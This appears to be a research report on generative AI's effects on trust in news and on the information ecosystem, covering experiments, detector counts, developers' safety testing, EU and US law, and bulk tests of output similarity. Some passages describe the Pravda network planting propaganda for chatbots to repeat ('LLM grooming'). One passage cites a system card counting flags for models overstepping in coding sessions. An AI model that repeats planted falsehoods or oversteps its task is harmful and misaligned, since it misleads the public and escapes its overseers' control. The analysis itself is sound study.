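| Concern and trust in a survey in February 2026 | No detectable change |

Trust in the newspaper itself also fell, yet readers visited it more, and about a third fewer of them cancelled over the five months. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes every source noisier, but a careful newspaper can protect its readers from some of the noise. The newspaper then becomes less reliable than it was but more valuable compared with other sources. Surveyed trust can therefore fall while people use trustworthy news more, and researchers who measured only trust would have reported harm.

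The drop in trust was small. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.019 points, from about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3. An earlier abstract of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* put the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations, twice the later figure, but that would also be small.

The reassuring half of this result can't be assumed to hold for everyone. About 94% of the people who took the quiz already paid for the newspaper, and one of the four researchers works there. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers did not change their behaviour. People who trust no outlet have no careful newspaper to turn to, and the experiment provides little evidence of what they do after learning that pictures can't be trusted. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* is a registered plan for an experiment that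 would extend the idea to video, but its roughly 150,000 participants would also be existing subscribers, in this case to a German outlet.

Experiments of this kind can't measure how much AI has already changed trust, because the comparison group also lives in a world full of synthetic pictures. Its members have read about deepfakes and probably seen a few. The difference between the two groups is therefore the effect of one more reminder, on top of whatever years of ambient exposure (contact with AI's effects through the shared environment) have already done to both. If AI had halved everyone's trust before February 2025, the experiment would have produced the same 0.05.

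This also complicates the null result from 2026. Readers who took the AI quiz may have forgotten it, or the other readers may have learned the same lesson from everyday life. Average concern was slightly lower in the 2026 survey than in 2025, which fits forgetting better, but the two surveys used different samples. Measuring the total effect on trust requires a baseline from before the technology spread, or a population it has not reached.

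### Counting AI-made material

Researchers count AI-written text using a detector, usually a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. The detector scores each page, and the researchers choose the score above which they call a page AI-written. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through a commercial detector. The AI-written share rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and levelled off at around half of new articles.

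To estimate the errors, Graphite ran the detector on articles from before ChatGPT, which it assumed people had written, and the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of them. The firm also generated articles with an AI model, and the detector missed 0.6% of those. If f is the share of human articles that the detector wrongly flags and m is the share of AI articles that it misses, then:

true AI share = (flagged share − f) / (1 − f − m)

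If Graphite's error rates are right, a flagged share of 50% means a true share of about 48%, so the errors hardly matter. The miss rate is the bigger concern, because Graphite measured it on unedited articles from a single model. In practice, people use many models and rewrite the results. If the detector missed 30% of those articles, the true share would be about 70%. False alarms matter more where AI text is uncommon. If the same detector flagged 5% of the articles in a carefully edited magazine, the true share could be under 1%, and most of the flags would be mistakes.

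AI-written articles also make up much less of what people read than their half share of new articles suggests. Graphite found that only about 14% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results were AI-written. Many of the other AI-written articles are presumably on sites that hardly anyone visits. Common Crawl's archive may also exaggerate the AI-written share of new articles, since many established publishers block it from collecting their pages. And AI-written articles can be accurate, so a site full of accurate machine-written recipes adds to the count without misleading anyone.

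AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything that the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). The figure covers only claims that fact-checkers thought worth checking, so it could rise because there are more AI fakes, because the fakes spread further, or because fact-checkers have become more interested in them.

Model collapse is sometimes cited as a further sign of pollution, but it concerns the quality of training data, and good models don't guarantee a well-informed public. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the output of the one before, so synthetic data largely replaced the original human data at each step. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the output turned to nonsense, which led to predictions that AI text on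 the web would ruin future models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added synthetic data to the original data instead, and the models did not collapse. The real web is closer to this second case, since old pages mostly stay available when new ones appear.

### 112 fakes, scored one at a time

A British project has tried to assess the effects of AI-generated content, which page counts don't measure. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. They include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. Assessors used a model of harm that researchers had developed over four years to judge whether each item gave a substantially false picture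 and whether it could contribute to specific consequences such as unrest, fraud or damage to health.

They judged 94 of the items (83.9%) substantially false or misleading, and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. They found substantive potential for specific consequences in 46 items (41.1%), and little or none in the other 66 (58.9%). Most of the potential consequences (39) could affect a large part of society or all of it, for instance through changes in political attitudes. Ten could affect a particular community, eight could affect individuals in general, such as the targets of scams, and one concerned a specific person.

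This is useful for deciding which fakes deserve attention, and it shows that most items even in this collection seemed fairly harmless when judged individually. The percentages don't describe AI content in general, because every item was already misinformation and Full Fact calls the collection a snapshot rather than an exhaustive sample. "Potential" is also an assessor's judgement, made without surveying the people who had watched the videos.

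The model allows for accumulation, because an assessor can mark an item as harmful for adding to repeated exposure to similar claims. But an assessor who looks at one item has to guess about the others. Suppose each of the 66 low-potential items made one viewer in 10,000 a little less willing to believe genuine footage. No assessor could detect that in a single item, so "little or none" would be a fair rating for each. Yet if the items had 20 million views in total, they would have produced 2,000 such changes. The scores would be the same if the items had no effect.

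Adding up scores also treats an item with ten million views the same as one with ten thousand. It can't detect a threshold, and it leaves out obvious jokes and genuine footage that people reject, both of which may matter for trust. Full Fact describes the 83.9% as items that add to the public's reasons to distrust information. That description is reasonable, but the figure doesn't measure whether trust has fallen.

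### Whether the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are exaggerated, mainly because the number of people who want misinformation limits how much is consumed. They point out that the internet already held far more of it than anyone could read, so a larger supply need not mean that people consume more, and that most people get most of their news from mainstream sources. They also doubt that better-quality misinformation will matter much, because people who spread falsehoods can already do so by putting a false caption on a real photograph. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, in *Beyond Credibility*, likewise note that other kinds of visual disinformation are more common than deepfakes.

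Exposure to fake news is also very uneven. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* that 1% of the American voters they followed accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. If AI mostly gives that 1% more of what they were already reading, the effect on everyone else may be slight. Evidence from Sudan partly supports this. Mohamed found that AI-made disinformation was still limited there and that people judged recordings mainly by their political loyalties and by who had posted them, so it is not clear that a better forgery would have changed many minds.

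Sceptics can extend their case to distrust. If more videos are fake, people should be less confident in unsourced ones, so it is a mistake to count a proportionate fall in confidence as harm in a survey. Trust in institutions is also an imperfect measure of AI's influence, since it was falling in many countries for other reasons.

Much of this is persuasive about people being fooled, but less so about the liar's dividend, which depends on how many people know about fakes rather than how many watch them. Exposure to fake news was concentrated in a small minority, but by the end of 2022, 92% of participants in one American experiment had heard of deepfakes. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, accepts the sceptics' premise but is still worried. He thinks the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real, rather than that AI material will dupe people, according to Walker (2026),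 in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*.

If false news is rare, as the sceptics argue, general distrust also looks more harmful. Suppose 5% of the news items that a person sees are false, and that the person believes 80% of the true items and 40% of the false ones. The person is then right about 79% of items. If the person becomes more discerning, and believes only 20% of the false items but still 80% of the true ones, that rises to 80%. If the person instead becomes more distrustful of all news, and believes 20% of the false items and 60% of the true ones, it falls to 61%. Because false items are rare, rejecting more of them improves accuracy only slightly, and rejecting true items as well can reduce it much more. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) made essentially this argument in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, where they recommended putting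 more effort into raising trust in reliable news.

It matters which kind of doubt AI produces. The experiments with warnings found the indiscriminate kind. The results for the German readers were mixed. They reported slightly less trust in everything, including the good newspaper, but then read more of it. People without a source like that may find it easier to doubt everything. Constant vigilance is tiring, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps told Walker, and it can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

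Doubt can do harm even when it is justified. If a witness films a real flood and sensible viewers can't tell whether to believe the video, their doubt is reasonable, but it keeps them from learning about the flood. Ferrara argues that societies may come to discount digital evidence altogether, and that this would be rational, though nothing measured so far comes close to that.

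## What is tested before release today and what the law asks for

Academics, a charity and a marketing firm have produced most of the evidence on trust and pollution so far. Developers know more about their own models than any of these groups do, but they rarely publish tests for either harm, and the law mostly doesn't require them to.

### What the tests cover

The broadest count of safety tests is now three years old. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. They searched academic databases and the documentation of major models, and asked other researchers for submissions. They sorted the evaluations by risk, by medium and by layer, meaning the model alone, people interacting with it, or the broader context. Weidinger and colleagues later reported that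 fewer than 6% of the evaluations took account of people interacting with a model and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. If each evaluation belongs to only one layer, at least 84% examined the model alone.

In the earlier count by Weidinger and Isaac, human interaction had the larger of the two small shares, 9.1%, so it is unclear which kind was rarer. The review also found only four evaluations of audio and none of video, but developers have since begun testing video generators such as Sora 2.

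Rauh and colleagues included an evaluation only if someone had applied it to a generative AI system, so the count can be low even for things people know how to measure. They left out existing tests for harmful video, for example, because nobody had run them on a generative model. An ordinary survey of trust in news would have failed the same condition. Rauh and colleagues argue that evaluators could fill the gap by borrowing existing methods from other fields, including long-running studies, ethnography and impact assessments. They think this rarely happens partly because AI practitioners know automated benchmarks and prefer them.

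### What developers report, and why

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 reports developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation) on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

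The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method. A paper about bias entered the data because it evaluated bias, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a thorough description of a bad test would score well.

Developers' reporting has declined, though not smoothly. The average across the seven topics fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 the next quarter. These averages are noisy because different companies release models in each quarter, and the 2022 figure covers only four models. Comparisons within a company are more convincing. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for its most recent release. Environmental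 reporting fell the most, from an average of 2.25 to 0.18 over the same three years.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said companies played down bias in the current political climate, and another said they kept quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Others blamed the difficulty of the work. One said sensitive content gets the most attention because people know how to measure it, while the other topics are "fairly nebulous". Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but people rarely volunteer such unflattering accounts of their own industry.

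The survey follows a published taxonomy that separates properties of a model from effects on people and society. Its seven topics all come from the first group, so it leaves out trust, inequality and concentration of authority, along with the rest of the second group. Reuel and colleagues wanted to judge developers on what they control and can assess before anyone builds a product on the model, and effects on trust depend on how people deploy it. That is a reasonable way to grade developers, but it means the largest survey of social impact reporting has no figure for the harms at issue here, and the downward trend it found is only indirect evidence about them.

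*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that companies ran 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators worked for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Weidinger and colleagues consider governments and civic groups best placed to study effects on society, but these groups would have to either join the few outside evaluators or work without the access those evaluators have.

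### Two developers' tests from 2026

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political deepfakes. In the political part of OpenAI's test, the new model's two versions let through a forbidden image for 0.35% and 0.71% of the prompts, compared with 1.06% for the previous model. These percentages match one, two and three failures in 282 prompts. OpenAI reports that the differences are not statistically significant, which is unsurprising if they rest on so few failures.

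The card contains no test of whether people believe the images or whether seeing them makes people doubt real photographs. It describes two measures that might help with that doubt, a record of origin attached to each image file and an invisible watermark. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem of provenance. Its *Deployment safety* page has since listed a card for a newer image model, Images 2.6, and that card also covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

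Anthropic's tests come somewhat closer to covering harms to public information. Anthropic introduced multi-turn election-integrity tests with Claude Opus 5, which gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Another Anthropic card lists tests of political even-handedness and malicious influence campaigns. Testers at least have to look at several outputs together to judge even-handedness. But an even-handed model could still fill a country's websites with mediocre articles, and the election tests measure the model's replies rather than what voters later believe.

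OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that a developer can forecast how often a behaviour will occur across large-scale use. OpenAI simulated the model's deployment on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model. The method works because a reviewer can judge from a coding session whether the model overstepped. OpenAI also measured factual errors in conversations that users had flagged for such errors, and cautioned that these error rates do not describe normal use. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many false statements the model will add to the information ecosystem.

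### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe harms, originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI tested whether articles written by GPT-4o and chats with it shifted people's opinions on political topics. They were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the model's text a "medium" risk.

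In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Its new framework tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

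Critics quickly objected to the decision. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other organisations, told Fortune (2025) that it "ignores context", because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that offers tools against manipulated media, thought it was a mistake given how persuasive AI was becoming. The change still stood in September 2026. The card for Images 2.5 lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

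Persuasion differs from diffuse harm, and restoring the old category would not have covered the flood video, since the clips in that example weren't meant to persuade anyone. The new criteria are the larger obstacle. A slow fall in trust is not instantaneous, nobody can reliably estimate one model's share of it, and it might never cause a countable death. It could perhaps qualify as irremediable, but it would still have to meet the other criteria.

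### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does mention harm to society. As the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) explains, it requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", and it set up an AI Office that can evaluate models too. (The duty applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others.)

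Article 3 of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and involves harm that can spread at scale. The market effect must come either from the number of people the models reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The Act's introductory recitals mention harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content.

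Eroded trust could plausibly meet most of this definition, but the first condition is harder to satisfy. A developer could argue that the liar's dividend comes from cheap video generators in general and is not specific to the most capable models. A specialised video model might also fall below the computing threshold, and then the duty would not apply to it. The Act addresses this harm separately, with labels rather than a test. It requires providers to mark synthetic output so that machines can recognise it, and its recitals justify this partly by the effect of such output on trust in the information ecosystem.

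The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A signatory must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This definition would cover an influence campaign but not a million unconnected jokes, because no one is pursuing a strategy through them.

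Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to freedom of information and to democratic processes, and it treats compounding or cascading effects as a sign that a risk may be systemic. So a developer has to consider effects on society as a whole. But the developer draws up its own list of risks, decides which are systemic, and has to evaluate the model only for those. A company could consider public trust, conclude in good faith that its model would have little effect on it, and not test for that risk.

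These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By December 2026 those powers were four months old, which is little time to settle what "society as a whole" requires. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. (The EU's Digital Services Act deals more directly with public debate, but its duties fall on large platforms and search engines.)

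### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. Both concern catastrophes, which they define by a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage, and by a list of ways the model must have contributed. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

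| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more |
| Or financial damage | More than $1 billion in property | At least $1 billion |
| Single incident required | Yes | Not in the definition |
| How the model must contribute | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or escape from its developer's or user's control | Creation or use of such a weapon; or conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it |

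California's requirement of a single incident rules out nearly all diffuse harms, and the list of contributions that count would rule them out anyway. Suppose 60 people assume that footage of an approaching flood is AI-generated, stay home and drown. That is one incident with more than 50 deaths, but neither definition would cover it, because no model helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

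This narrowness has advantages. A developer can tell roughly what the law requires, and a court could decide whether a catastrophe had occurred. A law that barred companies from reducing public trust would be much harder to enforce, and it might tempt a government to treat unwelcome criticism as a harm.

### Missing instruments or missing duties

The lack of tests for diffuse harms has two possible explanations. No accepted instrument exists for measuring them, which calls for research, and nobody is required to test for them, which calls for regulation.

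Missing instruments are not the whole explanation, because developers don't always report what they know how to measure. Companies reported their environmental impact in some detail in 2022 and then largely stopped, although they could still estimate it. Reuel and colleagues also conclude that incentives had changed. Persuasion is closer to the subject of this report. OpenAI ran a persuasion experiment on real people and dropped the category from its framework a year later. Researchers have also measured trust in news for decades, and Weidinger and Isaac suggested in 2023 that evaluators could adapt existing methods.

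Developers test for sensitive content more than anything else. Interviewees said both that it was easier to measure and that it was more damaging to a company's reputation. Either explanation would predict this focus, so the focus isn't evidence for one over the other.

The argument that developers lack the tools to test for a harm is strongest for loss of public trust. A developer could easily survey a thousand people about how much they trust the news, but it has no accepted way to predict how a model nobody has used would change the results, or to separate its own effect from its rivals'. If the law required developers to report such a prediction, they would produce numbers, but there would be little reason to believe them. The lack of a legal duty therefore better explains why simpler tests are missing, such as whether a model's images make people doubt real ones, than why there is no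 forecast for a whole country.

The two problems also sustain each other. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it can be measured, so a risk with no test goes untracked, and companies then have little reason to pay for developing one. Regulators are likewise reluctant to require a test that doesn't exist.

The EU may provide some evidence on whether the lack of a duty or the lack of an instrument matters more, since it has created a broad duty without specifying an instrument for measuring trust. If the main problem was the lack of a duty, developers' assessments should start to include effects on public information. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because the Code requires signatories to send their full reports to the AI Office but to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

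## Testing outputs in bulk and simulating their spread

Developers can already test for a few collective harms before release. Suppose the editors of forty community newsletters each ask a chatbot why the local river flooded, and all of them print the same plausible explanation. Residents who compare newsletters will think that forty people looked into it. A grader who reads one newsletter finds nothing wrong, but someone who reads all forty sees the problem in minutes. Evaluators can measure this sameness before release by generating many answers to the same question and comparing them.

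### How a bulk test works

Evaluators start with prompts that resemble real use, ideally from logs of real conversations, and have the model answer each one many times. To compare open-ended answers, they usually run them through an embedding model, software that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with lists a and b is:

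similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score for two texts is close to 1 if they are near-copies and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Evaluators average the score over every pair of answers to the same prompt, which is 1,225 pairs for fifty answers. When a question has a right answer, they can also count how often two models make the same mistake.

A similarity of 0.8 means little alone, so the evaluators need people's answers to the same prompts as a baseline. Finally, they scale the results by the use they expect:

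expected number of affected answers = total answers × sum of (share of use × rate), over all kinds of request

Such tests are fairly cheap. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large collection of tests, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. That is far less than the cost of training a leading model, though they present it as a sign of rising costs.

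### Better stories, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%.

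But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. Scores for the stories written without AI spanned only about 8 points, so the rise was around a tenth of that range. Ratings of single stories would have shown the gain to each writer but not the loss of variety across the collection.

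All of those writers used the same model, but answers from different models can also be alike. For *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a fork. Judged one at a time, the models were about as original as the people. But the average distance between two respondents' answers (one minus their similarity) was 0.46 for the models and 0.74 for the people, and the other two tests showed the same pattern. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising them $200 for the top score raised their distance only to 0.58. To check whether the models merely shared habits of phrasing, Wenger and Kenett also compared one-word answers alone. The gap was smaller, at 0.71 for the models and 0.85 for the people.

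In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model they tested 100 open-ended prompts from logs of real chatbot use and collected 50 answers to each prompt. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos.

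These figures are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for random pairs of answers, which they describe as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked instead at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two short metaphors about time will resemble each other whoever writes them. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the comparison with random pairs implied.

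Counting ideas is easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but did not use it because they suspected that most of the crowdsourced answers came from AI. Wenger and Kenett's result is stronger evidence because it includes a human baseline. They checked their volunteers' answers against answers that other researchers had gathered in person before chatbots were common, and the variety was broadly similar.

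A developer can act on a result like this before release. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the prompts to discourage clichés, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and they could classify fewer of the answers, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Shared mistakes

Sameness does more damage when the shared answer is wrong. If N sources make independent errors of similar size, averaging their answers cancels much of the error. If each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the N sources are worth fewer independent ones:

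effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one language model traded with one another on the answers to yes-or-no questions. Errors correlated at about 0.68 between copies, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

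Consulting rival companies' models helps little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, so by the formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

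Other kinds of question give similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, so better models may not restore the variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 on the measures least affected by extreme values. Averaging repeated answers from one model smooths out its random variation but leaves the error it shares with other models.

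Models may agree because a question is hard, just as two pupils who have never met may both fail the hardest question in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the multiple-choice data, allowing for each question's difficulty. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some turned slightly negative.

That does not prove the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard. In their demonstration, a set of very similar prediction programs appeared unrelated until the researchers added different kinds of program to the comparison. They concluded that the amount of "monoculture" an analyst finds depends on the baseline and on which models are in the sample.

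The dispute matters more for explaining why chatbots make the same mistakes than for judging how those mistakes affect the public. If someone doubts one chatbot's account of the flood and asks a second that is wrong in the same way, they get false confirmation, whether the cause is similar training or a hard question.

### Planted and unreliable sources

Evaluators can also check how often a model repeats material planted for it to find. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, did this with the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They believed the network was publishing for chatbots instead of human readers,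 a tactic now called LLM grooming. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24%, but this also counted cases where a chatbot gave no answer.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the citation to support the claim. Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, on which little but Pravda's version was available. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered.

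*LLMs grooming or data voids?* also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, choosing obscure ones, and counting some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. However, the paper's own sample is small, at 13 prompts on a single day. Nor does a data void rule out manipulation, since propagandists can exploit one by filling it, as an article in Lawfare argues.

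The 33% and 5% figures both depend on how many of the prompts were aimed at gaps, so neither is a rate for ordinary use. Suppose a model repeats a false claim in 20% of its answers to questions that only propaganda sites have covered, and in 0.1% of its other answers about the news. If half the test prompts are of the first kind, the measured failure rate is about 10%. If only one real question in 1,000 is of that kind, the rate in use is 0.12%. Over 100 million questions a month, that would still be about 120,000 answers, and it would matter whether they contained thousands of different errors or the same one.

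A developer also needs to know what people would have used instead of its chatbot. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot that makes a few errors could therefore leave people better informed if it replaces a search engine, but worse informed if it replaces a good newspaper.

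A test before release also uses the web as it is that week. When a river floods the following spring, there will be a data void during the first few hours, when people will be asking about the flood.

### Adding people to the model

A simulation can follow outputs after a model produces them. In an agent-based model, the programmer creates a population of simulated people, called agents, and connects them in a network that determines who sees whose posts. Each agent follows rules for what to believe and what to share. The programmer adds a stream of AI-generated content, runs the simulation for a number of steps, and records an outcome such as the average accuracy of the agents' beliefs. A second run without the AI content provides the baseline.

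In a hypothetical city of a million people, everyone knows that a bridge is open. Someone posts an AI-generated clip of it collapsing, and a platform shows the clip to 1,000 of them. Each viewer shares it with probability s, each share reaches 20 random people, and half of those who see the clip believe it. On average, each viewer passes the clip on to R = 20 × s others. If R is below 1, the clip dies out after roughly 1,000/(1 − R) people have seen it. If R is above 1, it keeps spreading until too few people are left who have not seen it.

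| Viewers who share the clip | R | People who see it | Average accuracy of beliefs about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | About 1,700 | 99.9% |
| 4% | 0.8 | About 5,000 | 99.8% |
| 6% | 1.2 | About 317,000 | 84% |

The clip and the model that made it are identical in all three rows. If the evaluators' best guess is that between 3% and 7% of viewers will share the clip, they cannot use the simulation to predict whether few people will see it or it will cause a citywide false alarm. Reporting the whole range would be honest but not much help with a release decision. The simulation is more useful for finding which assumption matters most, since a platform that halved sharing with a warning label would stop the clip in every row.

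Evaluators can reduce the guesswork by using real outputs. Kim and colleagues had language models rate real CVs against real job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

Random ranking is a weak baseline, however, because twenty careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. The shared errors of AI therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The overall harm is also unclear. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that applicants may benefit on average when employers use the same system, because those who get offers have more to choose from.

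### Language models as the simulated people

Researchers can give a language model a personal profile, show it a feed of posts and ask what it would do, instead of writing a rule for sharing. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) filled a simple social network with such agents. The agents sorted themselves into partisan groups, and a few accounts gained most of the attention, even though the network had no elaborate recommendation algorithm. Most of the remedies the researchers tried helped only modestly.

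These patterns resemble those on real platforms, but a simulation can reproduce them for the wrong reasons. In their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg found that many researchers validated such simulations only by judging whether the agents' behaviour seemed believable.

Comparisons of simulated people with real ones have given mixed results. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents matched their subjects' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the subjects matched their own answers two weeks later. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT only brief demographic and political profiles. Its answers were close on average to those in a real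 survey, but they varied too little from person to person, the relationships between variables were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later.

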